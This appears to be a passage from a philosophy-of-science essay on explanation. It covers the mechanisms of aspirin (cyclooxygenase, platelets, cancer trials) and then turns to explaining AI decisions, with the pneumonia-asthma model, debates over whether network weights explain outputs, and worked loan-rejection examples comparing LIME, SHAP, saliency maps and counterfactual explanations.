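Vane's test may also not have reflected what happens in inflamed tissue. COX-2 is the form of the enzyme that matters most there, and Schrör reports that salicylate and aspirin block it about equally well. Kenneth Wu and colleagues found that both drugs also interfere with the activation of the COX-2 gene, so cells make less of the enzyme. On either account, salicylate still works by lowering prostaglandins, although it doesn't acetylate anything.

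Finally, salicylate might reduce inflammation by a route that doesn't involve prostaglandins. One old theory is that it interferes with the way cells capture energy. Researchers showed in the 1950s that salicylates do this at anti-inflammatory doses, but Schrör says it is still unknown whether this contributes to the benefit.

If salicylate lowers prostaglandins by blocking COX-2 or reducing the amount of it, we have to give up the claim that aspirin reduces inflammation mainly through its acetyl group, but we can still say that it does so by lowering prostaglandins. Schrör takes roughly this position, and attributes most of aspirin's anti-inflammatory effect to salicylate. If salicylate works by another route, the prostaglandin explanation is incomplete for inflammation, and perhaps mostly wrong. We could test this by measuring prostaglandins in the inflamed joints of patients on salicylate.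 If the swelling went down while the prostaglandins stayed high, the prostaglandin explanation would fail for those patients.

The anomaly limits the explanation without refuting it. It counts against one account of how aspirin reduces inflammation, but it does not show that the evidence from DeWitt's altered enzyme was misleading or that prostaglandins have no effect on nerves.

### Aspirin's other targets

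Aspirin also acetylates many other proteins. In 1968 Richard Farr and colleagues mixed radioactively labeled aspirin with blood proteins, enzymes and nucleic acids, and found the label on albumin, antibodies and several enzymes. *Effects of Aspirin on Endothelial Function and Hypertension* (Dzeshka, Shantsila and Lip, 2016) puts the number of known targets at well over 500. One is an enzyme in blood vessels that makes nitric oxide, which relaxes the vessel wall. Acetylation makes this enzyme more active.

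Aspirin acetylates many proteins, but the concentrations required give one reason to credit cyclooxygenase with the relief of pain. In Majerus's experiments, the platelet enzyme took up the acetyl group at lower concentrations than the blood proteins did. Vane and Botting likewise distinguish the fast, selective reaction at low concentrations from the slow, indiscriminate one at high concentrations. A protein that aspirin acetylates only after hours in a strong solution is unlikely to explain the effect of one tablet.

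Ibuprofen provides a second reason. It has no acetyl group to transfer, but it blocks cyclooxygenase and relieves headaches, so this kind of relief doesn't require acetylating other proteins. The comparison can't rule out that aspirin gets some extra effect from one of its other targets, as it did by the second route in the invented model, but such an effect would only supplement the explanation.

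Paracetamol complicates the comparison between drugs. Sinniah, Yazid and Flower (2021), in *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond*, call it an anomaly for Vane's theory because it relieves pain and fever but only weakly blocks COX-1 and COX-2. But it lowers prostaglandin production in the brain and spinal cord of laboratory animals, and it blocks crude preparations of the enzyme from brain better than those from spleen. In 2002, researchers identified a variant of COX-1 in dogs that paracetamol blocks, but researchers dispute whether humans have a working version.

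We can't infer how a drug works from the fact that it relieves pain. Paracetamol also relieves pain, but it doesn't strongly block cyclooxygenase in the same tissues as aspirin. This doesn't weaken the evidence for aspirin's effect on the enzyme, because that evidence came from studying aspirin itself.

### Different effects need different explanations

People take aspirin for pain, for fever, to prevent blood clots and, more recently, in the hope of preventing cancer. How aspirin works is therefore several questions, and the evidence for the prostaglandin explanation is stronger for some than for others.

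The evidence is very good for fever. A. S. Milton and S. Wendlandt injected prostaglandin E₁ into the brains of cats, and the cats developed a fever. Paracetamol, which normally lowers fevers, had no effect on this one. We would expect this if the drug stops the brain from making prostaglandin, since the experimenters had supplied the prostaglandin themselves. In 1998 Fumitaka Ushikubi and colleagues bred mice without one of the receptors for prostaglandin E₂. These mice did not develop a fever after an injection of prostaglandin, or after an injection of a bacterial toxin that gives normal mice a fever. The toxin result is more important because it shows that a fever from an ordinary cause depends on this receptor.

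Aspirin's acetyl group matters for clotting in a way that it doesn't for inflammation. In 1967 Armand Quick reported that people bled longer from a small cut if they had taken aspirin, but not if they had taken salicylate, which lacks that group. Willis later proposed that aspirin stops platelets from making a short-lived, still undiscovered factor that causes them to clump, and thromboxane A₂ later proved to fit this description.

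The permanent bond explains why a small dose is enough. Platelets have no nucleus and can make very little new enzyme, so a platelet exposed to aspirin is affected for the rest of its life. Rocca and Petrucci report that 100 mg a day suppresses 97 to 99% of thromboxane production in healthy people, and that recovery takes 7 to 10 days after the last dose. Pain relief requires more aspirin and wears off much sooner.

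Patients with essential thrombocythaemia, a disease in which the body makes too many platelets, provided a further test. In about 80% of them, the usual daily dose of aspirin doesn't fully suppress thromboxane. Their enzyme might have changed so that aspirin could no longer block it, or they might be making new platelets so quickly that many have never been exposed to the drug. When researchers added aspirin to the patients' blood in the laboratory, thromboxane production fell to the same level as in healthy people. This rules out a resistant enzyme and favours the explanation that the patients make new platelets too quickly.

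A large trial also compared aspirin with terutroban, a drug that blocks the thromboxane receptor without reducing thromboxane production. Dzeshka and colleagues report the results in patients who had already had a stroke or mini-stroke. In each group, about 11% had another stroke, had a heart attack or died of a vascular cause. We would expect similar rates if aspirin protects these patients mainly by reducing thromboxane. But the trial had no placebo group, so it can't show how much either drug helped, and two drugs can work equally well for different reasons.

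Cancer is the least settled case. Hall and Benndorf (2022), in *Aspirin sensitivity of PIK3CA-mutated Colorectal Cancer*, review evidence that aspirin helps patients whose bowel tumours have a mutation in the PIK3CA gene. They conclude that the reason is unclear and may not involve cyclooxygenase. In a trial in Scandinavia and Finland, published in 2025, patients took 160 mg of aspirin or a placebo daily for three years after surgery for bowel cancer. Among those with the most common PIK3CA mutations, the cancer came back within three years in 7.7% of the aspirin group and 14.1% of the placebo group.

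The trial showed that aspirin made a difference, but not how. In an experiment on mice published in *Nature* the same year, Jie Yang, Rahul Roychoudhuri and colleagues found that thromboxane from platelets suppresses T cells, the immune cells that can destroy tumour cells as they spread to other organs. Aspirin reduced this spread, and so did deleting COX-1 only in platelets, which shows that the platelets' own enzyme matters. When the researchers removed ARHGEF1, a protein through which thromboxane acts on T cells, the T cells attacked the spreading tumours more strongly. The benefit of lowering thromboxane depended on this protein being present.

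This explanation of how aspirin limits the spread of cancer in mice is well tested. It shouldn't be applied directly to the patients in the trial, because nobody has shown that their benefit came from the same T cells, and the mouse experiment doesn't explain why a PIK3CA mutation should matter. The explanation also concerns the spread of existing tumours, not the appearance of new ones. In a trial that Hall and Benndorf describe, people aged about 70 and over who took 100 mg of aspirin a day had a higher death rate than those on placebo, and most of the deaths in the aspirin group were from cancer. An explanation of why aspirin slows the spread of cancer has to be compatible with that result, though it needn't account for it.

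### How far down to trace the mechanism

We can ask "why?" again at each step of the aspirin explanation. Once we know that an acetyl group blocks the enzyme's channel, we can ask why the group binds to one particular serine, and then about the behaviour of electrons.

Philosophers called the new mechanists have tried to say what such an explanation must contain. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain change. In the aspirin case, the entities include the drug, the enzyme and the nerve ending, and the activities include acetylating, blocking and binding. The organisation matters too, because an acetyl group on the outer surface of the enzyme would leave the channel open.

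An explanation with missing parts is called a sketch. "Aspirin blocks something in the tissue that makes it hurt" was a fair sketch in 1965, and it was a problem only if someone treated it as complete. Filling in the missing parts also makes an explanation easier to test. DeWitt and his colleagues could change the serine only because others had found it.

Machamer, Darden and Craver hold that the description of a mechanism stops at parts that the researchers in a field accept as basic for their purposes. Pharmacologists usually stop at chemical bonds, and a chemist might not. This seems to make the depth of an explanation a matter of custom. But custom, like an audience's interests, only selects the question, and the facts determine how much detail the answer needs:

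| Question | Detail that the answer needs |
|---|---|
| Why does aspirin relieve pain more than a sugar pill? | It lowers prostaglandins, which make nerve endings more sensitive. |
| Why does ibuprofen relieve the same pain? | Both drugs block cyclooxygenase. |
| Why does one dose affect platelets for about a week? | The acetyl group stays on the enzyme, and platelets can hardly make more. |
| Why can aspirin harm the stomach? | COX-1 makes prostaglandins that protect the stomach lining. |

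Mentioning the serine is too much detail for answering the question about ibuprofen, which doesn't bind to it permanently, but it is necessary for answering the question about platelets. The earlier example of the pigeon and the scarlet target illustrates the same point about proportion.

Craver has also proposed a test for whether something is part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and setting off the behaviour of the whole should change the part. COX-2 passes for inflammatory pain, since blocking it reduces the pain and inflaming the tissue makes the cells produce more of it. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that we can't intervene on a whole without also changing some of its parts, so the second half of the test doesn't meet Woodward's conditions on an intervention. They are right that it isn't a clean test of causation,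 but it is still useful for finding parts that an explanation has left out.

Knowing one part of a mechanism in detail doesn't guarantee that we know the rest. Once chemists knew that the channel in COX-2 was wider than the one in COX-1, drug companies designed drugs that fit it and have little effect on COX-1, hoping to relieve arthritis without harming the stomach. The drugs relieved arthritis, and Sinniah and colleagues say that they gave patients with stomach irritation another option without removing the problem. But in 2004 Merck withdrew one of them, rofecoxib, after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among the patients who took it. Many researchers attributed the harm to a loss of prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and keeps platelets from clumping. Dzeshka and colleagues note that newer evidence points to COX-1, not COX-2, as the main source of prostacyclin in blood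 vessels, so the explanation of the harm is in dispute.

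## Deciding what is to be explained in an AI decision

An AI decision can raise three questions. Suppose a model, a program that has learned from past cases, predicts that a pneumonia patient has a low risk of dying. Her doctor may want to know why the model made that prediction for her, why it predicts a low risk for patients like her, or why patients like her seldom die. The doctor could mean any of these by asking "Why is she low-risk?", and a true answer to one can be a false answer to another.

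### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, a network had an 86% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a weight and adds up the results. But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

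They did so because another program, whose rules people could read, had learned a rule that assigned pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than other patients'.

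The networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients. But they couldn't read the networks, so they couldn't know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers only had to change one weight to correct that model.

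Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They trained a model that adds up a score for each factor and for a few pairs of factors. It predicted deaths slightly better than logistic regression and was still readable. It also lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspect that patients in these two groups had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

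The model turns a total score s into a probability of death with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Every patient starts from a score of about −2.2, or a risk of 10%. Suppose a patient's age and test results add 0.3 and her asthma subtracts 0.4 (these two numbers are invented). Her total is −2.3, a risk of about 9%. Without the asthma score, her total would be −1.9, a risk of about 13%.

### Three questions about one patient

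Each of the doctor's questions has a good answer in this case:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the model give her a risk of 9% rather than 13%? | Her record lists asthma, and the model scores asthma at −0.4. |
| Why does the model lower the risk for asthma in general? | Patients with asthma died less often in the records it learned from. |
| Why did patients with asthma die less often? | Hospitals gave them intensive care. |

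"Because she has asthma" is therefore a true explanation of the output, but a false explanation of how pneumonia will affect her. Asthma doesn't make pneumonia milder, so there is no protective effect to explain.

Asthma may well have lowered the death rate in those hospitals, because it got patients into intensive care. It would then have worked by two opposed routes, like the birth-control pill, which both causes blood clots and prevents them. But the project wanted the model to help decide whom to admit, and sending asthma patients home would have removed the intensive care that protected them. The pattern was stable only as long as nobody acted on it in this way. Caruana (2022) therefore describes the uncorrected model as correct for insurers, who need to predict deaths under existing care, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

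We can often explain a model's general behaviour by changing how it is trained. Face-recognition systems used to be much less accurate for people with darker skin, and developers suspected the training photographs, which showed mostly light-skinned people. *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman, 2026) reports that the gap shrank considerably once developers made the photographs more representative. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) describes similar experiments in particle physics. Adding certain physical quantities to a network's training data hardly improved its performance, but removing all information about them ruined it. The network had evidently been working out those quantities itself, though the experiments didn't show how.

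Even someone who asks only about a single output may need to know how the system was trained. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) therefore classifies explanations both by what they explain and by what they use to explain it. *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) gives the example of Nora, a competent applicant whom a hiring program rejects. The company may have defined a good employee as one who stays a long time, and trained the program to predict that. Nora would surely want to know this, but she wouldn't learn it from a list of the features in her application that counted against her.

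### The evidence that links a model to its subject

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that weak evidence connecting a model to its subject limits what we can understand through the model more than ignorance of its inner workings does. She calls this weakness "link uncertainty". Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move when too few of their neighbours are like them, and separate neighbourhoods form even if each household has only a mild preference. To understand real segregation through Schelling's model, we need evidence about how people choose where to live, but we don't need to know how someone programmed the model.

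The pneumonia case supports her. Anyone can read every score in the later model, yet the asthma score is still misleading about the disease. To see why, the researchers needed to know how hospitals treated these patients, and the model contained no information about that. But being able to read the model helped them see which evidence to look for, since nobody knew to ask about chest pain until a readable model gave it a negative score.

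Good evidence that a model predicts correctly is also not enough to explain what it predicts. Boge and Mosig make this point with AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. A great deal of evidence links its predictions to real proteins, but that evidence doesn't provide a mechanism that explains why the proteins fold as they do. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, quote an example from two structural biologists. AlphaFold2 can accurately predict the shape of a single chain of haemoglobin without having learned what makes the chain fold. In nature, the chain would never take that shape on its own or without haem, the iron-containing molecule it holds.

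Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept Sullivan's claim only for a weak kind of understanding. They think scientists can learn about proteins in general from a network they don't understand, but can't learn from it why proteins fold as they do. This seems right for AlphaFold2 by itself. Boge and Mosig add that an account of what a model has picked up can still help explain the world if researchers turn it into a claim they can test. One such claim is that asthma patients survive because they get intensive care. A hospital could test this by comparing asthma patients who went to intensive care with equally ill asthma patients who didn't.

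### Classifications, and how and why

After a program labels a photograph of a mole "malignant", we can still ask why it gave that label or why the mole is malignant. The label is a classification, and in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, the philosopher Juan Durán objects to treating classifications as explanations. He doesn't insist on any one theory of what should link an explanans to its explanandum. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) says he concludes that current methods of explainable AI (XAI) don't produce genuine explanations.

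The label "malignant" can help to explain something else about a mole, such as why it is growing. But that explanation needs evidence that the mole is malignant, and the program's label is only as reliable as its record on similar moles.

His later chapter, *Explainable Medical AI* (2025), separates how-explanations from why-explanations and says technical researchers have concentrated on the first kind. It argues that explaining why a program recommends a certain dose, or calls a mole malignant, has great moral as well as scientific value. A doctor could follow every calculation a network performed on a photograph and still not know what about the mole made the difference. Philosophers disagree about whether a complete record of those calculations would be an explanation.

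### Whether a network's weights explain its output

Erasmus and colleagues argue that it would. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into classes by the density of the breast tissue, which affects the risk of cancer. It has 18 layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before, using weights that set how strongly one unit affects another. We can deduce the network's choice of class from its weights and connections, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that it picks the most probable class. They count this deduction as a DN explanation in which the weights and the rule serve as laws.

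They also argue that complexity doesn't stop a deduction from being an explanation. If an output follows from a law and some facts, it also follows from those facts and any longer list of laws that together entail that law. The longer deduction is harder to follow but still a deduction. They conclude that people who call accurate networks "less explainable" mean that the explanations are harder to understand.

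An invented network shows what such a deduction looks like. F is 1 if a pneumonia patient has a fever, and A is 1 if she has asthma; otherwise they are 0. The network has two inner units, h₁ and h₂, and calls a patient high-risk if her score is above 1.5:

h₁ = max(0, 2F − A)

h₂ = max(0, A − F)

score = h₁ − h₂

For a patient with a fever and asthma, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the score is 1, so the network classifies her as low-risk. If she did not have asthma, h₁ would be 2, h₂ would still be 0 and the score would be 2, so the network would classify her as high-risk.

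Páez objects in *Axe the X in XAI* that a list of weights is not a law. Hempel held that no finite list of particular facts can be one, and a trained network's weights are such a list. The objection is correct, but the deduction doesn't need the weights to be laws. We can count them among the particular facts, along with the patient's fever and asthma. The general premise is that a computer running this program calculates its output by these formulas. We can work out from this premise what would happen in cases that nobody has tried, which we can't do from the fact that everyone on the Greenbury school board was bald. A strict follower of Hempel might still reject the premise because it concerns one particular program. But Galileo's law of falling bodies concerns one particular planet, and Woodward would ask only that the premise hold under some interventions, which it does.

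Páez also points out, correctly, that no class of inputs guarantees a correct decision. That point concerns whether the patient is really at low risk. The deduction explains why the network classified her as low-risk, so it works equally well when the network is wrong. If a program makes random choices, the premises must include the random numbers it drew, or the explanation must be statistical.

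Páez next objects that nobody can check the weights. Networks with different weights can behave identically. In the small network, we could swap the formulas for h₁ and h₂ and calculate the score as h₂ − h₁, and every patient would get the same result. Páez infers that we can never tell which of the equivalent networks produced an output, and so can't know that our explanation is true.

The developer's computer stores the network's weights in a file, so we don't have to work them out from the network's behaviour. Anyone with the file can read the weights and repeat the calculation, but a patient, or a researcher who can only send questions to a company's server, usually doesn't have it. The objection therefore applies to people without access, and publishing the file would answer it. Even without publication, the explanation can be true although these people can't check it.

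Publishing the file wouldn't make the network intelligible, and Páez has a better argument on this point. In a network, the effect of one input often depends on the others. Asthma changes the small network's output for patients with a fever, but the network rates patients without a fever as low-risk whether or not they have asthma. We can see this because there are only four kinds of patient. In a network with millions of weights, we could read every weight and still not know what difference asthma makes.

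Páez sums up his case as a dilemma. If "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, then every output trivially has one. If it means a true account that someone can give, then one is not always available. The second half fails for a network whose weights we can read, because the weights and the input provide a true account. But that account is still somewhat trivial, since the same weights would serve for every output the network has ever given, and only the input would change.

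The list also fails the check for relevance. Since h₂ is 0 for our patient with or without asthma, we could multiply its weight in the score by a hundred without changing either result. The weight is as irrelevant to her classification as John Jones's pills are to his not being pregnant. Erasmus and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse but don't stop it from being one, and that the complexity of accurate networks isn't irrelevant in this way. But some of that complexity is usually irrelevant to any single output, and most of the full list is irrelevant, like most of a record of every molecule's path in a gas.

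"She has asthma, and with the same fever and no asthma the network would have called her high-risk" is a much better explanation. It follows from the weights, it is true, and a doctor could use it. Erasmus and colleagues call this step "interpretation", which means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and talk of "understandable AI", and he judges people's understanding by what they can do with a system. He would also accept simplified accounts that aren't strictly true. We can adopt his test and still require truth, because a doctor who relies on a false claim about what the network would have done may treat the next patient wrongly.

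### Whether a network needs a mathematical explanation

Buijsman argues that explanations of a network are mathematical, not causal. Developers define a network as a function from inputs to outputs, and the same program can run on many machines, so it can't be identical with any of them. Páez likewise holds that talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy, because the units pass on numbers, not physical quantities. The computer's circuits do have causes and effects, but different circuits may run the program each time.

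Buijsman still thinks that we can ask what would have happened if the input had been different. He removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions on an intervention and finds that a change to a network's input can meet them. For example, a new input can affect the output only through the function.

As with the flagpole, Buijsman has to show why the explanation runs in one direction, from input to output. Some programs search for the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output, so we can reason in both directions. Buijsman answers that a computer must have the input before it can calculate the output. If someone overwrites the output while the program is running, the input doesn't change.

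This is the right solution, but it relies on the running computer, because a mathematical function has no before and after. Suppose that a memory fault changes the 2 in the formula for h₁ to a 3. For the patient with a fever and asthma, h₁ becomes 2 and the computer reports "high-risk", although the function its developers specified gives "low-risk". We can explain this report by the fault but not by the specified function. Buijsman recognises that the function and the computer agree only when nothing malfunctions, and takes this as a reason to keep the program separate from the machine. It seems a better reason to say that the decision the doctor receives has causes, since that decision comes from the machine.

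An engineer can also intervene inside the program while it runs. If she sets h₁ to 2 and leaves the patient's record and the weights alone, the result changes from low-risk to high-risk. Another computer would store h₁ in different circuits, but "h₁ is 2" covers all of them, as "red" covered both scarlet and crimson for the pigeon. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, also favours explaining AI systems by their mechanisms, as biologists explain cells.

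Some facts about AI models do need a mathematical explanation. Buijsman gives an example from research on fairness. Suppose that we want a test for carriers of a disease to flag the same share of women as of men. We also want it to flag the same share t of carriers in both groups, and the same share f of non-carriers. If a fraction b of a group are carriers, the test flags this share of the group:

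tb + f(1 − b) = f + b(t − f)

If 20% of women and 10% of men are carriers, and the test flags 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers, it flags 26% of women and 18% of men. These shares can be equal only if the carrier rate is the same in both groups or if the test flags carriers and non-carriers at the same rate, which would make it useless. As long as more women than men are carriers, every useful model would fail at least one of the three requirements, so a developer who asks why her model fails one will not find the answer in its weights or its training data.

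## Testing explanations that cite the inputs of an AI decision

Most tools for explaining AI decisions cite the inputs, such as an applicant's income or the pixels of a scan, rather than the weights. Many are feature attribution methods, which give each input a share of the credit for the output. These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a study by Krishna and colleagues that ran six methods on four tasks. When two methods ranked the inputs behind the same prediction, the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the methods may be wrong, or they may be measuring different dependences. It helps to try them on a model simple enough that we already know how it works.

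McDonnell describes a lender whose program rejects a loan application, which the lender explains by saying the applicant's employment contract is too short. But the program would have rejected her anyway because of her ethnicity, a bias it learned from old records. McDonnell gives no numbers. In a numerical version with a flagged postcode as the second ground, the program outputs 1 (reject) if the applicant has a short contract, a flagged postcode or both, and 0 (approve) otherwise. Ruth has both. Changing only one leaves the output at 1, because the other acts as a backup, like Billy's rock. Changing both makes it 0.

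### Fitting a simple formula

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random.
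3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, usually a sum with one coefficient for each of a few parts.

The formula is a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the complicated one. Anyone who cites one of its coefficients claims that, for inputs much like this one, removing the corresponding part changes the complicated model's output by about the coefficient's value.

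Identifying the inputs a model relies on can expose a bad model even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and his colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of new messages right. For one message, LIME showed that the classifier was relying on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

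In Ruth's case, removing a part means replacing her short contract with a long one or her flagged postcode with an unflagged one, so there are only four possible applicants. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula is

output = 0.25 + 0.5 × (short contract) + 0.5 × (flagged postcode)

where each bracket is 1 if Ruth has that fault and 0 if she doesn't. But LIME is supposed to favour close copies. If a copy with one change counts half as much as the original, and a copy with two changes a quarter as much, each coefficient drops to a third. If they count a tenth and a hundredth as much, each drops to about 0.09, because the program rejects all the copies that still carry much weight. The program and the applicant are the same each time. Only a setting chosen by the user has changed.

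Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple sum may not fit a model that behaves irregularly even near the input, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. They also thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to its random choice of copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. A simple precaution is to run LIME several times and see whether the coefficients change.

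### Sharing out the credit

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to divide a model's output among its inputs, and named the method SHAP. We start with a baseline output, add the applicant's details one at a time, and record how much each changes the output. The credit for an input i is the average change over every possible order:

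φᵢ = average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs added before i, and v(S) is the output when we know only the inputs in S. If the baseline is an applicant with neither fault, Ruth's credits are:

| Order | Credit to contract | Credit to postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, then postcode | 1 | 0 |
| Postcode, then contract | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, an absent input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall if we alter the model so that the input contributes more. These are sensible rules for dividing credit, but they don't guarantee that 0.5 describes what would happen if Ruth changed her contract.

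The credits also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with a long contract and a flagged postcode, both of Ruth's inputs get 0 credit, because the program rejects that applicant too.

### Measuring sensitivity

A saliency map shows which pixels of an image a model's output is sensitive to. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as we alter each pixel slightly. For a model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the two weights. An explanation that cites such a map is a claim about tiny changes to that image, and large changes may have quite different effects.

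To apply this to Ruth, we have to let each fault vary between 0 and 1. Suppose the program adds the two faults and caps the total at 1. Ruth's total is 2, so slightly reducing either fault leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a remedy called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. If the baseline is no faults, the output rises until both faults reach 0.5 and then stays flat. The average gradient for each fault is 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

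Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out another problem with saliency maps for images in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. If a map highlights a kidney, we still don't know whether the model recognised a kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. They think explanations work better for medical records, where an input such as a glucose level has a clear meaning.

### Searching for the smallest change

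A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would change the output. The developer chooses how to measure the distance between inputs, and a program searches for the nearest one with a different output. For Ruth, the search would return a longer contract and an unflagged postcode, since no smaller change brings approval. If the developer forbids changes to the postcode because few people can move house to get a loan, the search finds nothing, which Ruth would also want to know.

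Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that "counterfactual" means something different in the study of causes. The search changes only what is on the application form, but if Ruth really moved, she might lose her job, and then her contract would change too.

### What to tell the applicant

All of these answers are correct, but they answer different questions:

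| Explanation | Question it answers | How it could mislead Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| "Your contract is short." | What is one ground that was enough for rejection? | She may wait for a longer contract and apply again, only to fail. |
| "Both gradients are zero." | Would a small change to one input help? | She may conclude that neither input matters. |
| "Contract 0.5, postcode 0.5." | How do we divide the difference between her and an applicant with neither fault? | She may think that a longer contract would get her halfway to a loan. |
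| "With a longer contract and an unflagged postcode, we would have approved you." | Why did the program reject her rather than approve her? | She may think that one of the changes would be enough, unless the lender says it wouldn't. |

The Shapley values are especially unhelpful to Ruth. Suppose a second lender rejects only applicants who have both faults. Whichever fault we add second gets all the credit for the rejection, so each fault again averages 0.5. But this lender would approve Ruth if she changed either one. Her Shapley values are the same for both lenders, even though she would need different advice for each.

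*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) sorts explanations by the change the person asking wants to make. Ruth wants to change her application, while a developer may want to change the program. For the developer, a credit of 0.5 is a good reason to find out why the program uses postcodes at all, particularly if they stand in for ethnicity.

McDonnell recommends asking why the program rejected the applicant rather than accepting her. "Your contract is short" can't answer that, because the program would have rejected her even with a longer contract, and noticing this may reveal the hidden reason. The clearest answer for Ruth is that the program's rule is to reject anyone with a short contract or a flagged postcode, and she has both.

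### Buijsman's standard

Buijsman applies Woodward's theory to tools that explain AI decisions by citing their inputs. He holds that an explanation needs a generalisation that relates changes in the input to changes in the output. The generalisation must match the model's output, within a chosen margin, for the actual input and for at least one altered input that gives a different output.

Saliency maps and lists of credits don't meet this standard, because they show which inputs matter but not what the output would be if we changed them. Buijsman says that a counterfactual isn't enough by itself either. If a baseball breaks a window, the window would have survived if the earth had been much heavier, but that explains little to anyone who doesn't know that the ball would have hit the ground first. He also mentions an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana" but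 labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. To predict which other pictures the classifier will mislabel, we need a rule, perhaps that it labels mostly yellow pictures "banana".

LIME produces a rule, so we can check it. With equal weights, its formula gives Ruth 1.25, an applicant with one fault 0.75, and an applicant with neither fault 0.25. The true outputs are 1, 1 and 0. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the formula fails if we allow a margin of only 0.1.

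Buijsman still regards maps and credits as useful for finding faults in a model. The evidence that rules help people more is mixed. He cites a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on a system that advised on insulin doses. Compared with no explanation, rules helped people identify the factor behind the advice, while contrasting examples did not. But the rules didn't help people predict what the system would do. The experimenters suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each covered only one decision.

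Buijsman's minimum seems too low for anyone who has to act on an explanation. The rule "The program rejects short contracts and approves long ones" passes because it is correct both for Ruth and for an applicant with a long contract and an unflagged postcode. Yet it wrongly predicts that Ruth would get the loan with a longer contract. For Buijsman, wider coverage makes an explanation better. A safer minimum would also require the rule to hold when we change each cited input by itself.

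### An input that the model ignores

Shapley values can also give credit to an input that the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that are always equal. Both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the model outputs X₁. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference of 0.5 is divided between the inputs.

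The result depends on what we expect the output to be when we know only that X₂ is 1. If we go by correlations, X₁ must also be 1, so we expect an output of 1. If we instead intervene by setting X₂ to 1 and letting X₁ vary as it usually does, we expect 0.5.

| | From correlations | From interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, neither input known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only X₁ known | 1 | 1 |
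| Expected output, only X₂ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to X₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Credit to X₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional figures are right, because the inputs cause the output and changing X₂ does nothing. We can calculate these figures without knowing how the inputs affect one another in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by correlations, which are hard to compute, so they approximated them by assuming that the inputs were independent. This in effect gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and that researchers who try to bring SHAP closer to its definition are making it worse.

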